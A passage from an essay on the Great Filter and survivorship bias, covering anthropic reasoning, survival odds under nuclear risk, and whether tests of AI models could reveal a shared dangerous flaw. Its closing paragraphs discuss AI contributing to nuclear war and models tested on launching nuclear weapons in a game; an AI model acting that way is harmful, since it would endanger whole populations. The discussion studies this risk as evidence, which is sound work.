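We cannot infer from Earth's history how often planets produce civilizations. As Bostrom explained, anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happened on nearly every suitable planet or only one. Earth may therefore be a reasonable sample of planets with civilizations, but not of planets in general. Bailey later made the mistake of treating Earth as a typical planet, arguing that life and intelligence should therefore be common and that the filter probably lies ahead.

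Bailey explains that the absence of past disasters is misleading in a similar way. Suppose a disaster strikes half of all inhabited planets and kills everyone on nine out of ten of the planets it strikes. Of every 100 planets, 50 escape it and 5 survive it. Only 5 of the 55 surviving populations, or 9 percent, would find traces of the disaster, even though it struck half of all planets.

*The Great Filter isn't magic either* points out that a long record of surviving with nuclear weapons can still count against nuclear war as a filter. For only one in 100 million civilizations to survive 200 years of this risk, the hazard would have to be about 9.2 percent a year. At that rate, a civilization would have less than one chance in 1,500 of surviving 80 years with nuclear weapons, as humanity has. The same bias towards survivors weakens this evidence, and AI could do little to start a war for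 most of those years, so the record reveals very little about the danger AI adds.

Laboratory evidence applies to other worlds better than historical evidence does. If physicists on Earth proved that a cheap device could destroy a planet, the same danger would exist wherever the materials were available. Failing to find such a device would be less informative, because there might be one nobody had thought of.

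Tests of AI could also show whether different designs share a dangerous flaw. So far, models often behave differently from one another, as they did in Touchent's nuclear game. This is some evidence against a universal tendency to launch nuclear weapons, but not against a flaw that appears only in much more powerful AI. Today's models also have far more in common with one another than with anything aliens might build, since they learned from human writing and mostly use similar methods. If every AI on Earth had the same fault, researchers would still have to work out whether it came from mathematics that applies to any AI or from the human writing and methods behind these models.
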